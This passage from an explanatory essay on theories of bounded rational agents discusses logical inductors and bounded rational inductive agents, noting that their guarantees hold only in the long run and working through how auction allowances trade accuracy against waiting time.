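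The wide set is therefore correct if we don't specify how the players' moves are related. To predict play, we would have to specify this relation. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of their agents' actions converge to mixed Nash and correlated equilibria. They could have required agents to randomise their tests, which would stop the tests from systematically lining up with an opponent's moves. They chose not to because they want a theory that also applies to agents with no independent source of randomness.

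### What the guarantees say about one decision

The guarantees for logical inductors and bounded rational inductive agents concern only the long run. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary ones, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful bound on how long its prices take to become accurate, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

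In the auction, the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$ keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards by more than 0.00002 per round over the first million rounds, but it can also cause long delays. Suppose an established hypothesis bids 0.5 in every round, and the thousandth hypothesis on the list would do better. The thousandth hypothesis must save more than 0.5 from its allowance before it can win an auction, which takes about $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds.

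An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also meets the requirements. It cuts the wait to about 63 billion rounds but raises the limit on average overestimation in the first million rounds to 0.003. The wait also depends on the hypothesis's position in the list. Under this allowance, it would be only about 660 rounds for the tenth hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their theory can't tell anyone how best to spend ten hours of computing time, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. They argue that no theory could do this for every problem, and that we should require only that an agent learn over many decisions. So two drivers who meet once may both satisfy either standard and still crash.
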